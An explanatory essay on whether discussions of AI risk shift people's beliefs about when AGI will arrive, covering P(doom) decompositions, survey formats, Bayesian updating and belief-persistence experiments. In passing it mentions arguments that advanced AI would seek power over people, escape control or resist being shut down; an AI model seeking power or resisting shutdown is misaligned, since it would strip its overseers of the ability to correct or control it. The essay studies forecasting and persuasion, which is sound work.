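# Do discussions of AI risk change people's beliefs about when AGI will arrive?

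## What a timeline belief is and what a discussion of AI risk contains

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Surveys differ on the exact definition, and Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite writers who argue that AGI is already here. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A timeline belief is a person's belief about whether, and by when, either will arrive, and many people hold one without ever having put a date on it.

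People who discuss the dangers of AI often give a risk estimate, commonly called P(doom), which is their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most research on whether arguments about AI risk change minds has measured this estimate before and after a debate or reading. Researchers have rarely asked the same people twice when they expect AGI to arrive. Either belief can change without the other, so it helps to distinguish them first.

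### Three beliefs inside one estimate

A person can hold separate views on whether AGI will ever arrive, when it will, and what will happen if it does. For example, someone may be certain that AGI is possible but think it is two centuries away, while someone else may expect it within five years and think it will be harmless.

The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), kept "whether" and "when" apart. In April and May 2026 it asked a standing panel of AI experts, known as LEAP, how probable it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it happened. AGI here meant a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost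 of human labour. The median expert gave 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second. It is tempting to read this as "experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050", but 2050 is only the halfway point of the 80%, so the chance by that year is about 40%. The experts put a 75% chance on arrival by 2065 if AGI comes at all, which makes 60% overall, so even odds fall somewhere between the two years. (Multiplying group medians is rough, but the correction runs in the right direction.)

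The third belief enters when somebody states a risk estimate. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker AI, the sum is:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by 2100)

A discussion of AI risk can raise a listener's risk estimate without changing their timeline belief. For example, a listener might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100 and catastrophe a 5% chance if it does, for a risk estimate of 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%. If a talk on how hard advanced AI would be to control persuades them to raise the 5% to 20%, their risk estimate rises to 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%, but the 60% stays the same.

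A person's timeline can also change while their overall risk estimate stays the same. Suppose a listener raises the probability that AGI arrives from 60% to 90%, but lowers the risk if it does arrive from 5% to 3.3%. Their overall risk estimate is still about 3%, so an experimenter who recorded only that number would miss both changes. The two factors are also not fully independent. Growiec and Prettner list short timelines among the reasons why efforts to make AI safe may fail, because short timelines leave researchers little time.

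*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument that AI poses an existential risk into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Only the first is about when AI will arrive: by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks conferring real power, make plans, and understand what gaining power over people would involve. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the same argument and labels this premise "Timelines". The other five cover the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of making them safe, whether they would seek power, whether that would disempower humanity, and whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%.

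In May 2022 Carlsmith added that the estimate had risen above 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises. Raising the arrival premise from 65% to certainty, with the other five unchanged, gives just under 8%, so at least part of the increase must have come from beliefs about what happens after such systems become possible. Usually a published P(doom) can't be analysed this way, because the person who gave it never broke it down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), and each person's figure mixes views on timelines, the difficulty of controlling AI, governance and the ways things might go wrong.

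Growiec and Prettner show how similar estimates of AI risk can hide different beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. Their formula multiplies the probability that it arrives within a set period by the probability that AI takes over the main decisions, then by the probability that its goals are wrong from the start or go wrong later. A person who puts 50% on every step gets a risk of 19%. A person who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, but thinks a takeover only 30% likely, can get 20%. The two would give nearly the same P(doom) in a survey, though they disagree sharply about arrival. Growiec and Prettner stress that these examples are illustrative, as they knew of no survey that had asked experts about each step separately.

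### How surveys ask about arrival

The simplest timeline question is whether AGI will ever exist. A yes or no answer doesn't show when the respondent expects it, so someone who goes from expecting AGI in 2300 to expecting it in 2040 would answer yes both times.

Most large surveys collect numerical forecasts in one of two ways. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used both in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Half the AI researchers in their sample were given fixed years and estimated probabilities, such as the chance that a milestone would be reached within 10, 20 or 50 years. The other half were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the years. Researchers given fixed years made considerably later forecasts, although the two methods should logically produce the same curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review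 of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

The two numerical forms also differ in which changes they can detect. Suppose the year by which someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving moves from 2045 to 2035. Asked for the probability of AGI by 2100, the same person might go from 96% to 98%, which looks like almost no change. A fixed-year question detects a shift only if the respondent is unsure whether AGI will arrive by that year. A fixed-probability question can be impossible to answer, because someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving has no 50% year to report.

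*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissue of a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran more than a decade earlier, let respondents choose "never" or a year up to 5000. For a 50% chance of arrival, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because a few very late answers raise the mean and no answer can be early enough to balance them. The choice between mean and median could therefore decide the result of a before-and-after study. One participant who moved from 4000 to 2100 would make a small group's mean decades earlier but might not change the median. A move from "never" to 2100 is arguably a larger change of mind, but it can't be measured in years.

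Another approach is to ask people how far they agree with a statement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about nine statements, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field defined AGI as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In the first round of answers, 42% agreed with the statement. It combines a belief about timing with a judgement about what deserves worry, and Field classed it as a concern about priorities. Two experts who both expect AGI in 2060 could disagree about the statement, and either could change their answer without changing the date they expect. Another of Field's statements, that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, is closer to a forecast but still isn't one, because an expert could reject it and expect a new method to arrive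 next year.

Even specialists confuse these forms. In one LEAP question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked which of three scenarios would best match the future, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. These are different because a scenario can be the closest of the three and still turn out mostly wrong. The institute agreed to revise the report after critics objected, in an exchange that continued under titotal's forum post *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*. LEAP's AGI question is about when most panelists will agree that AGI has arrived, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but doesn't expect most colleagues to accept that until 2045 should answer 2045.

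Researchers cannot safely convert one form into another afterwards. To find out whether a discussion changed a timeline belief, they have to ask the same people the same question before and after it, with the same definition of AGI.

### What people argue about when they argue about AI risk

Whether such a change is likely depends partly on what gets said. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) gives the fullest inventory. It analyses the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews, typically two to three hours long, with AI researchers, company heads and critics of the technology. The analysis covers all but two of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently summarised each guest's remarks on AI and broke them into reasoning chains, each made up of a conclusion and its supporting premises. A third model compared the two versions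 and produced a final one. The models also labelled every premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement, and filled in premises that the guest had left unspoken.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation. This is somewhat reassuring, but the students compared the chains with model-written summaries rather than with the interviews, and they had used the same 30 summaries to criticise an earlier version of the system.

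The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues then sorted the arguments on each side under five questions.

| Question in dispute | Optimistic chains | Pessimistic chains | What the claims concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge? | 21 | 35 | Arrival and pace |
| Can people engineer AI's motives and keep control? | 29 | 35 | Control |
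| Is the danger human misuse or AI acting by itself? | 12 | 16 | Harm |
| Will advanced AI protect humanity or succeed it? | 20 | 16 | Harm and values |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 19 | 13 | Values and priorities |

One row is devoted to arrival, but much of it is about other things. Its largest pessimistic group is 11 chains about technology outgrowing human wisdom and oversight. Another ten are about AI that improves itself and escapes control. Several optimistic chains are based on the claim that progress will be gradual, or that a runaway AI would exhaust the planet's energy. On a strict reading, 21 of the 216 chains, about a tenth, depend on how near advanced AI is. Ten of these are optimistic, on the grounds that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nine are pessimistic, on the grounds that superhuman AI may come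 before safeguards are ready, sooner than people expect. The other two, filed under precaution, are based on the claim that a distant or unknown date makes the risk less urgent. Distance comes up in passing in other chains.

The remaining arguments mostly assume that AGI will arrive. The most common pessimistic argument, with 14 chains, begins with AI systems becoming vastly more capable and gives reasons why their goals would leave no room for people. A listener who finds it convincing has a reason to raise the probability of catastrophe given AGI, but no reason to expect AGI sooner.

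Yann LeCun, the AI researcher, argued on the podcast that AI will improve by degrees, starting about as clever as a cat, that engineers will add guardrails along the way, and that good systems can be used against rogue ones. Another guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues traced the two men's disagreement to three questions: whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether good systems could make a catastrophe recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second chance. The first question calls for a forecast of how gradually AI will progress, but neither man's argument, as the models extracted it, contains a date.

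Koçak and colleagues found that 40% of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk were causal, 26% were forecasts, and 11% were about values. "Forecast" covers any claim about the future, including LeCun's prediction that everyone will have an AI assistant to filter out manipulation, so the 26% does not measure how often guests differed over when AGI would arrive. The pace of AI development and deployment was still the most frequent topic in the whole collection, with 427 of 3,215 topic labels. A listener who followed the series would therefore have heard plenty about timelines, though often in a different part of the conversation from extinction.

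The podcast is one programme with one host, and its guests are unusually well informed. Koçak and colleagues also compared arguments by people who mostly never met, and they did not measure anyone's beliefs. Their work describes the content of the arguments, which gives some reason to expect that talk about AI risk will affect the conditional half of the formula more than the arrival half.

### Why it matters whether timelines move

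Those who try to inform the public or AI researchers may convince someone that AGI would be very dangerous without getting them to act. That person may still believe that AGI is centuries away and that people alive then will be better placed to deal with it. Two of the podcast's guests made much the same argument. Someone who holds this view needs evidence about AI progress rather than about control. Field compares scepticism about AI risk with scepticism about climate science, which delayed policy, and thinks the consequences could be catastrophic.

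Field also warns that undue alarm could deprive society of the technology's benefits. Four guests on the podcast went further and argued that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and draws attention away from more concrete problems, while six others blamed complacency and denial for holding back safety work. People who suspect that talk of AI risk spreads alarm may mean that it makes audiences believe AGI is closer than the evidence warrants, or that it makes them more afraid of what AGI would do without changing when they expect it. A better account of AI progress would help with the first problem but do little for the second. P(doom) could rise in either case, so critics need a separate question about when AGI will arrive as much as campaigners do.

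## How much a discussion should change a forecast

People can keep the same timeline after a discussion of AI risk without being stubborn, since they may have heard nothing new to them or nothing that bears on when AGI will arrive. To judge whether they changed their forecast too little, we need a standard for how much they should have changed it. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability based on evidence. By that standard, a well-read person should normally change their timeline very little, while a newcomer could reasonably change theirs a good deal.

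### Bayes' rule and a worked example

A person's probability before receiving a piece of evidence is their prior, and their probability afterwards is their posterior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of lecture notes, gives a version of the rule that amounts to this:

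posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The probability of the claim after seeing the evidence depends on both this ratio and the claim's probability beforehand. In one of Liang's examples, a positive medical test is 19 times as probable in a person with the condition as in a person without it. But only 1% of people have the condition, so someone who tests positive has only a 16% chance of having it.

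Suppose that, before hearing a discussion, a listener gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2050, or odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. If AGI will arrive by then, speakers should already be able to point to signs of it, so the listener puts the chance of hearing a convincing case for arrival by 2050 at 0.7. If it won't, the listener puts that chance at 0.4, because a good speaker can make a bad forecast sound plausible.

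A convincing case then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, which raises the odds to 2.625, or a probability of 0.724. The absence of a convincing case is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which lowers the odds to 0.75, or a probability of 0.429.

### Why the expected change is zero

Before the discussion, the listener's chance of hearing a convincing case is 0.60 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.58. Their expected posterior is therefore:

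0.58 × 0.724 + 0.42 × 0.429 = 0.60

This equals the prior, as it would with any other numbers. Multiplying the chance of each outcome by the posterior that follows it gives the probability that the outcome occurs and the claim is true. Adding these probabilities over all outcomes gives the prior probability that the claim is true. Liang explains the intuition by asking why someone who expects more information to change their mind hasn't changed it already.

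A study can find an average change in belief even if every participant follows the rule. The rule averages over the different discussions that one person might have heard, whereas most experiments give many people the same text. If a thousand people with a prior of 60% read the same article and all find it convincing, they should all move to 72.4%, which raises the group's average by about 12 points.

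Even if each person attended a different discussion, the average forecast would probably shift a little, because AGI either will or won't arrive by 2050. If it will, 70% of the listeners should hear a convincing case and their average posterior should be 0.635, compared with 0.547 if it won't. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, proved that a Bayesian's expected posterior for whatever is true is never below their prior. In this example, the average moves only 3.5 points up or 5.3 points down, although every individual moves by 12 or 17. A study with 25 participants could easily miss a shift that small, since chance alone would throw its average off by nearly three points.

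### How much individual movement to expect

A forecast can change a lot even when its expected change is zero. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) measure movement as the square of the change in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that a Bayesian's expected movement equals their expected reduction in uncertainty.

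For the listener above, expected movement is 0.58 × 0.124² + 0.42 × 0.171², or about 0.021. Their uncertainty starts at 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240. It falls to 0.200 after a convincing case but rises slightly, to 0.245, after an unconvincing one, because 43% is closer to 50% than 60% is. The average afterwards is 0.219, about 0.021 lower than at the start.

The proof takes one line of algebra. When a probability moves from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

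(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since q equals p on average, the right-hand side is zero on average.

By the end of 2050 the listener will know whether AGI arrived, so their uncertainty will have fallen from 0.24 to zero, and by this equality they should expect 0.24 of movement in total. The discussion accounts for 0.021 of that, or about 9%, which is a lot for one evening. Taking the square root of 0.021 gives a typical change of about 15 percentage points. A discussion that removed only 1% of the listener's uncertainty, which is perhaps more realistic, should still typically move their forecast about five points up or down.

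Real forecasters don't match the formula exactly. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. One conversation is probably weak evidence about 2050. If these findings carry over, a general reluctance to update is unlikely to explain why a forecast doesn't move after one conversation. They may not carry over, since few people have built a career or a public reputation on the kind of event those forecasters were judging.

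The formula is also poor at detecting stubbornness in a single discussion. If someone ignores everything they hear, their belief doesn't move and their uncertainty doesn't fall, so both sides of the formula are zero. Augenblick and Rabin show that even a long run of tiny changes in one person's belief can't prove that the person is irrational. Their example is a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe. Each day without one should raise an observer's confidence very slightly, and if the gaffe never comes, the observer reaches certainty with hardly any movement. A researcher needs an independent estimate of how strong the evidence was for unmoved listeners before calling them unreasonable.

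### Reasons to expect little change

Most of the arguments about existential risk that Koçak and colleagues collected have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for when AGI will arrive. For example, people are about as likely to argue that an advanced AI system would resist being shut down whether AGI is ten years away or a hundred, so a listener who accepts that argument can be right not to change their timeline.

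Familiar arguments should also have little effect, even when they are good. Suppose an AI researcher arrived at a forecast of 72% partly because of an argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.75. If they hear the same argument from someone else and raise their forecast to 82%, they have counted it twice. An expert whose forecast doesn't change after a standard presentation may have taken its arguments into account years ago.

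People whose probability is already near 0 or 1 have little room to move in percentage points.

| Prior for AGI by 2050 | Posterior, likelihood ratio 1.75 | Posterior, likelihood ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 30.4% | 55.6% |
| 60% | 72.4% | 88.2% |
| 98% | 98.8% | 99.6% |

A sceptic who goes from 2% to 3.4% has responded as strongly to the evidence as a listener who goes from 60% to 72.4%, but in a study that compared percentage points, the sceptic would appear unmoved. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, someone whose forecast is 98% should expect less movement from everything they will ever learn about the question than the listener at 60% should expect from one discussion.

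People who want to persuade others choose which evidence to present. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models a sender who picks one piece of evidence to pass on and a receiver who knows how the sender picks. The receiver subtracts the bias they expect from the evidence. A listener who thinks a campaigner's examples make AGI look five years closer than it is would treat a talk pointing to 2035 as evidence for 2040.

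A good argument can lose most of its force as evidence when the speaker has selected it. Suppose the speaker is so skilled that the listener would expect a convincing case with probability 0.7 if AGI is coming by 2050 and 0.65 if it isn't. Hearing one should then raise the listener's probability of AGI by 2050 from 60% to only 62%. A poor case from the same speaker should lower it to 56%, because there may be few good arguments if such a skilled speaker couldn't find a better one. But a listener who discounts too much, by assuming that every worried speaker is a campaigner, will ignore good evidence.

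### Reasons to expect some change

A newcomer may be hearing for the first time how quickly AI systems have improved, or that some of the people building them expect AGI soon. Both bear directly on arrival. The newcomer also probably holds their prior loosely, and that makes a large difference. If a person's belief about the arrival year and the evidence about it both follow bell curves, the posterior mean is an average of the two, and whichever is more precise gets more weight. Liang gives the formula:

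posterior mean = prior mean + w × (evidence − prior mean), where w = prior variance / (prior variance + evidence variance)

Suppose two people both expect AGI in 2060 and hear evidence that points to 2040, with a standard deviation of 20 years. One is new to the subject, and their own belief also has a standard deviation of 20 years. The weight they should give the evidence, w, is one half, so they should move their forecast to 2050. The other has studied the subject and has a standard deviation of five years, so w is about 0.06 and they should move their forecast just over a year earlier. This is only a sketch, because real beliefs about AGI have a long tail of late dates. There is some evidence that people update this way. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) cites work by Roth and Wohlfart in which people who were less confident in their priors updated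 roughly twice as much as those who were more confident.

An expert's worry can be evidence even if the expert gives no date. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. For example, a researcher who gives up a good job because of AI risk probably doesn't think AGI is 200 years away. The more surprising an expert's worry is, the more it should change a listener's forecast. Among thousands of AI researchers, some would be worried whatever the evidence, and those are the ones who get invited to speak about it. A second worried expert who was persuaded by the first adds less evidence than one who reached that view independently.

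A discussion of risk could also lead someone to expect AGI later. Suppose a listener gives AGI by 2050 a 65% chance without strict regulation and a 40% chance with it, and thinks strict regulation is 20% likely. Their overall forecast is 60%. If a frightening talk persuades them that governments will be alarmed too, they might raise the chance of strict regulation to 40%, and their overall forecast should fall to 55%. The same talk might also have raised the forecast by five points by revealing that experts expect AGI soon. A survey would then show no change, because the two reasonable changes cancelled out.

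### When somebody else can predict the change

An experimenter who has read an article before handing it out can predict that newcomers will shorten their timelines if it contains striking results about AI progress that most of them don't know. The newcomers can't predict this, because as far as they know the article might be unimpressive. The rule that a person's current forecast should match the average forecast they expect to hold later applies only to their own expectations, so a predictable shift in a study's average doesn't show that its participants were gullible.

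Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, draws the same distinction. In standard Bayesian models, a better-informed observer can predict how two people's opinions will move apart, but the two people can't. Dorst argues that real people often do predict it. For example, Dorst could tell beforehand that reading a book by Steven Pinker would increase Dorst's optimism about the economic system and that reading one by Thomas Piketty would reduce it. Likewise, someone who signs up for a weekend with AI safety campaigners may well know that they will come home more alarmed.

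On the standard account, predictable changes in belief are irrational, but Dorst thinks they can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is hard to know how to respond to it. In one example, a solver sees some letters with gaps between them and starts out 50% confident that the letters can be completed to form a word. If the solver finds a word, their confidence goes to 100%. If they don't, they may have missed it, so they stay close to 50%. Over many puzzles, their average confidence that there is a word rises. Dorst suggests that arguments can persuade people predictably in a similar way, by making the evidence for one side easier to recognise than the evidence for the other.

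One objection is that failing to find a word is evidence that there isn't one. A solver who starts at 50% and normally finds 60% of the words that exist should drop to 29% after a failed search, which keeps the average across successful and failed searches at 50%. Dorst's case depends on solvers being reasonably unsure how good they are at searching. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that predictable shifts of this kind can be rational. But the uncertainty Dorst describes is realistic for people listening to arguments about AGI, because few of them know how likely they would be to spot the flaw in a forecast about 2050.

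### Making foreseeable changes now

Carlsmith, whose six-premise argument gave a 5% chance of catastrophe, applied the expected-posterior rule to AI in a 2023 essay. He observes that some people start worrying about AI risk only after a company releases a better model. This makes sense if the model surprised them. But many of them already expected AI to improve about that much, and Carlsmith thinks they should have been worried in advance.

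The essay's main example involves GPT-6, which was then a hypothetical future model. Someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if they met such a model, and at 10% otherwise. Their estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But the danger feels abstract from a distance, and they might guess that a scary-smart model would only raise their estimate to 20%, which would give 18% today. If GPT-6 then turns out as they expected, their estimate will jump to 50% only because they failed to predict their own reaction.

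Carlsmith allows for changes whose direction is predictable. A person who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise to 100%. The 1% chance that it will fall to zero balances the likely small rise. But the rule limits how far a person can expect their probability to move. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for a claim will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold, because the average would then exceed the prior. So somebody who gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance should be at least 90% confident that they will never raise it to 50%. People who are nearly certain of a catastrophe face the same limit on how much more hopeful they can expect to become.

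Carlsmith's own figures had this problem. The 5% risk, combined with a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by 2070, implied a risk of about 8% if they did. Soon after publishing, Carlsmith realised that they expected to be far more scared when facing such systems than an 8% risk would justify, and concluded that 5% was too low.

People can also have good reason to expect their risk estimates to rise. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, about a passenger on a river boat. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after one mile. They will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. Raising it to 50% would be much harder to justify. A person who thinks AGI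 is likely but probably harmless should similarly expect to become somewhat more worried as AGI gets closer.

The same reasoning applies to a discussion that somebody hasn't yet had. If a person who gives AGI by 2050 a 20% chance is sure that an evening with AI researchers would raise their estimate to 50%, they should either raise it now or decide that their later self would be mistaken. Carlsmith accepts that the later self isn't always right. People with a phobia of flying know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts the later self more, because it will have seen more, but says this is a matter of judgement. He also warns against keeping an old estimate for the sake of consistency. A person who finds that their earlier estimate was careless should correct it, even to a figure they once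 thought they would almost certainly never reach.

### Why two reasonable people may still disagree

If an opinion is evidence, we might expect two people who keep exchanging opinions to end up agreeing. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under two strict conditions, two people must assign the same probability to an event, however different their information. They must start from the same prior (their probability before getting that information), and their posteriors (their probabilities after getting it) must be common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

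Liang's proof starts from the set of situations that the two people can't jointly rule out. If it is common knowledge that one of them gives the claim a probability of, say, 30%, then that person would give it 30% on any information they might hold within that set. The claim's probability across the whole set must then also be 30%. The same reasoning applies to the other person, and since the set and the prior are the same for both, their probabilities must be equal.

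Liang also describes a later result by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, who showed how people could reach agreement by talking. In the example, Bob and Carly start with the same prior over nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and want to know whether the true state is 3 or 4. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so Bob puts the probability at one third. Carly knows only that it is between 1 and 4, so Carly says one half. Neither changes their estimate after hearing the other's, and they announce the same numbers again. If Bob had instead known that the state was 4, 5 or 6, Bob would also have started at one third, but would have become certain that it was 4 after hearing Carly's first answer. Carly can therefore infer from Bob's unchanged answer that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and moves to one third.

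Two people can agree without having shared all they know. In another of Liang's examples, both people put the probability of a claim at one half, see that they agree and stop, although their combined information would have proved the claim true. Two guests who both give AGI by 2050 a 50% chance may likewise have good reason to keep talking.

In practice, people who disagree rarely meet Aumann's conditions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the assumption of identical priors problematic and note that it is hard to make people's honest posteriors common knowledge. They add that disagreements about whether to go ahead with a project often persist after a thorough briefing and a joint discussion. Disagreements about AI timelines seem an especially bad fit for Aumann's conditions. One person may start from the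 record of technologies that arrived decades late and another from the recent rate of AI progress, and there is no agreed way to choose between those starting points. Each may also suspect the other of exaggerating for an audience or reasoning badly, and so have less reason to update on the other's forecast.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) ran a forecasting tournament that ended with two camps still divided over existential risk. They wrote that this disagreement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents. Bayesian agents with different priors could have kept disagreeing without making any mistake, but they should have changed their forecasts if either side had told the other something new and relevant.

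## How belief persistence and motivated reasoning are measured

Belief persistence means keeping a belief after encountering evidence or arguments against it. One possible cause is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence according to the conclusion one wants to reach. Researchers can measure persistence by asking the same question before and after people see the evidence or arguments, but they have to infer motives by ruling out legitimate reasons for not changing one's mind, such as a strong prior or a source that doesn't deserve trust. Psychologists developed ways to do this mostly in experiments on politics, health and conspiracy theories rather than AI.

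### What a before-and-after study can establish

The simplest design asks people what they believe, gives them something to read or discuss, and asks again. But their answers can change even if the material had no effect. Suppose a researcher recruits people who give AGI by 2050 less than a 10% chance and has them attend a talk. Some of them firmly hold that view, while others would usually say 20% but happened to answer low that day. A week later, many in the second group will return to their usual answer, so the average will rise even if the talk changed nobody's mind. This effect, called regression to the mean, can distort any study that selects people for their extreme answers, as studies of committed sceptics do.

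A control group solves this problem. If the researcher randomly assigns people to hear either the talk or one on an unrelated subject, both groups should drift back by about the same amount, and the difference between them is the effect of the talk. The control group also accounts for outside events, such as the release of an impressive AI model between the two questions.

A control group that reads about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, doesn't remove demand effects, in which participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Only the participants who read an essay on why AGI is near can tell which way their date is supposed to move. Paying participants for accuracy helps if the outcome will be known soon. Otherwise, the researcher can give a third group an essay arguing that AGI is far off, or ask for the second estimate in a survey that looks unrelated.

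Participants may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would make a persuasive talk look ineffective. To check for this, researchers can randomly assign some participants to answer only after the talk, then compare their average answer with the average second answer of those who answered both before and after.

A follow-up survey some weeks later shows whether a change in belief lasted once people had time to forget the arguments. It also weakens demand effects, because participants have less reason to please the researcher by then. But some people will ignore the follow-up, and those who disliked the discussion may be the most likely to ignore it. If so, a study that counts only those who reply could overstate how well the change lasted.

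### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In a classic 1975 experiment on belief persistence, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to read pairs of suicide notes and pick out the real one in each pair. The experimenter told them how many they had got right, but had fixed the scores in advance, so some heard that they had done very well and others that they had done badly. After the experimenter admitted that the scores were fake, students who had heard a high score still rated their performance and ability above those who had heard a low one.

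The researchers had assigned the scores at random, so the groups shouldn't have differed beforehand, and once the researchers admitted this, neither group had any evidence about its ability. A common explanation is that students who hear a high score think of reasons for it, such as a talent for reading people, and still believe those reasons after learning the score was meaningless. In a second experiment, the researchers also explained this tendency to the students, and most of the effect disappeared. Wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation, because students who had heard a low score kept a low opinion of their ability, which they presumably didn't want.

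In 1979 Charles Lord, Ross and Lepper studied beliefs people already held. They gave 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, two invented studies to read. One concluded that the penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. One method compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so that a preference for one method couldn't explain the results. Both sides rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. After reading both, supporters reported being more in favour of the death penalty than before, and opponents more against it.

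The reported shift depended on the researchers asking students how far their views had changed, instead of comparing ratings from before and after. When Arthur Miller and colleagues used both measures in 1993, their students also reported moving further apart, but comparing their ratings showed no such movement. People may not remember what they thought an hour ago, and may treat a question about whether they changed their mind as a chance to restate which side they are on. Asking people whether a talk made them expect AGI sooner could therefore give a different result from asking them for a year before and after the talk.

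In a more extreme case, known as the backfire effect, a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. In 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported that they had tested 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and hadn't found the effect on any of them. People generally moved towards the facts, they reported, even when the facts embarrassed their own side.

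Counterarguments may still backfire in narrower conditions. *The Fairest Test*, a post in a researcher's newsletter, describes an experiment that used counterarguments tailored to each participant's deeply held views. Mild counterarguments made people less certain, but vitriolic ones made their attitudes more extreme. This suggests tone may matter in discussions of AI risk, which can get heated.

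### Why an unmoved belief may be reasonable

The students in the death-penalty experiment looked biased because they trusted the study that agreed with them. But someone with no stake in the answer should do much the same. Suppose two readers think a source is equally likely to be good, in which case it is right 90% of the time, or useless, in which case it might as well toss a coin. The source reports that a certain claim is true. One reader had given the claim a 5% chance. For that reader, the probability of this report from a good source is:

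0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

Suppose two readers see a source assert a claim. Both think the source is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time), but one had given the claim a 5% chance of being true and the other 95%. For the first reader, the probability that a good source would assert the claim is 0.14, and the probability that a useless one would is 0.5. Their confidence that the source is good should therefore fall from 50% to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.5), or 22%. By the same calculation, the second reader's confidence should rise to 63%. They end up with opposite opinions of the source although neither cares whether the claim is true.

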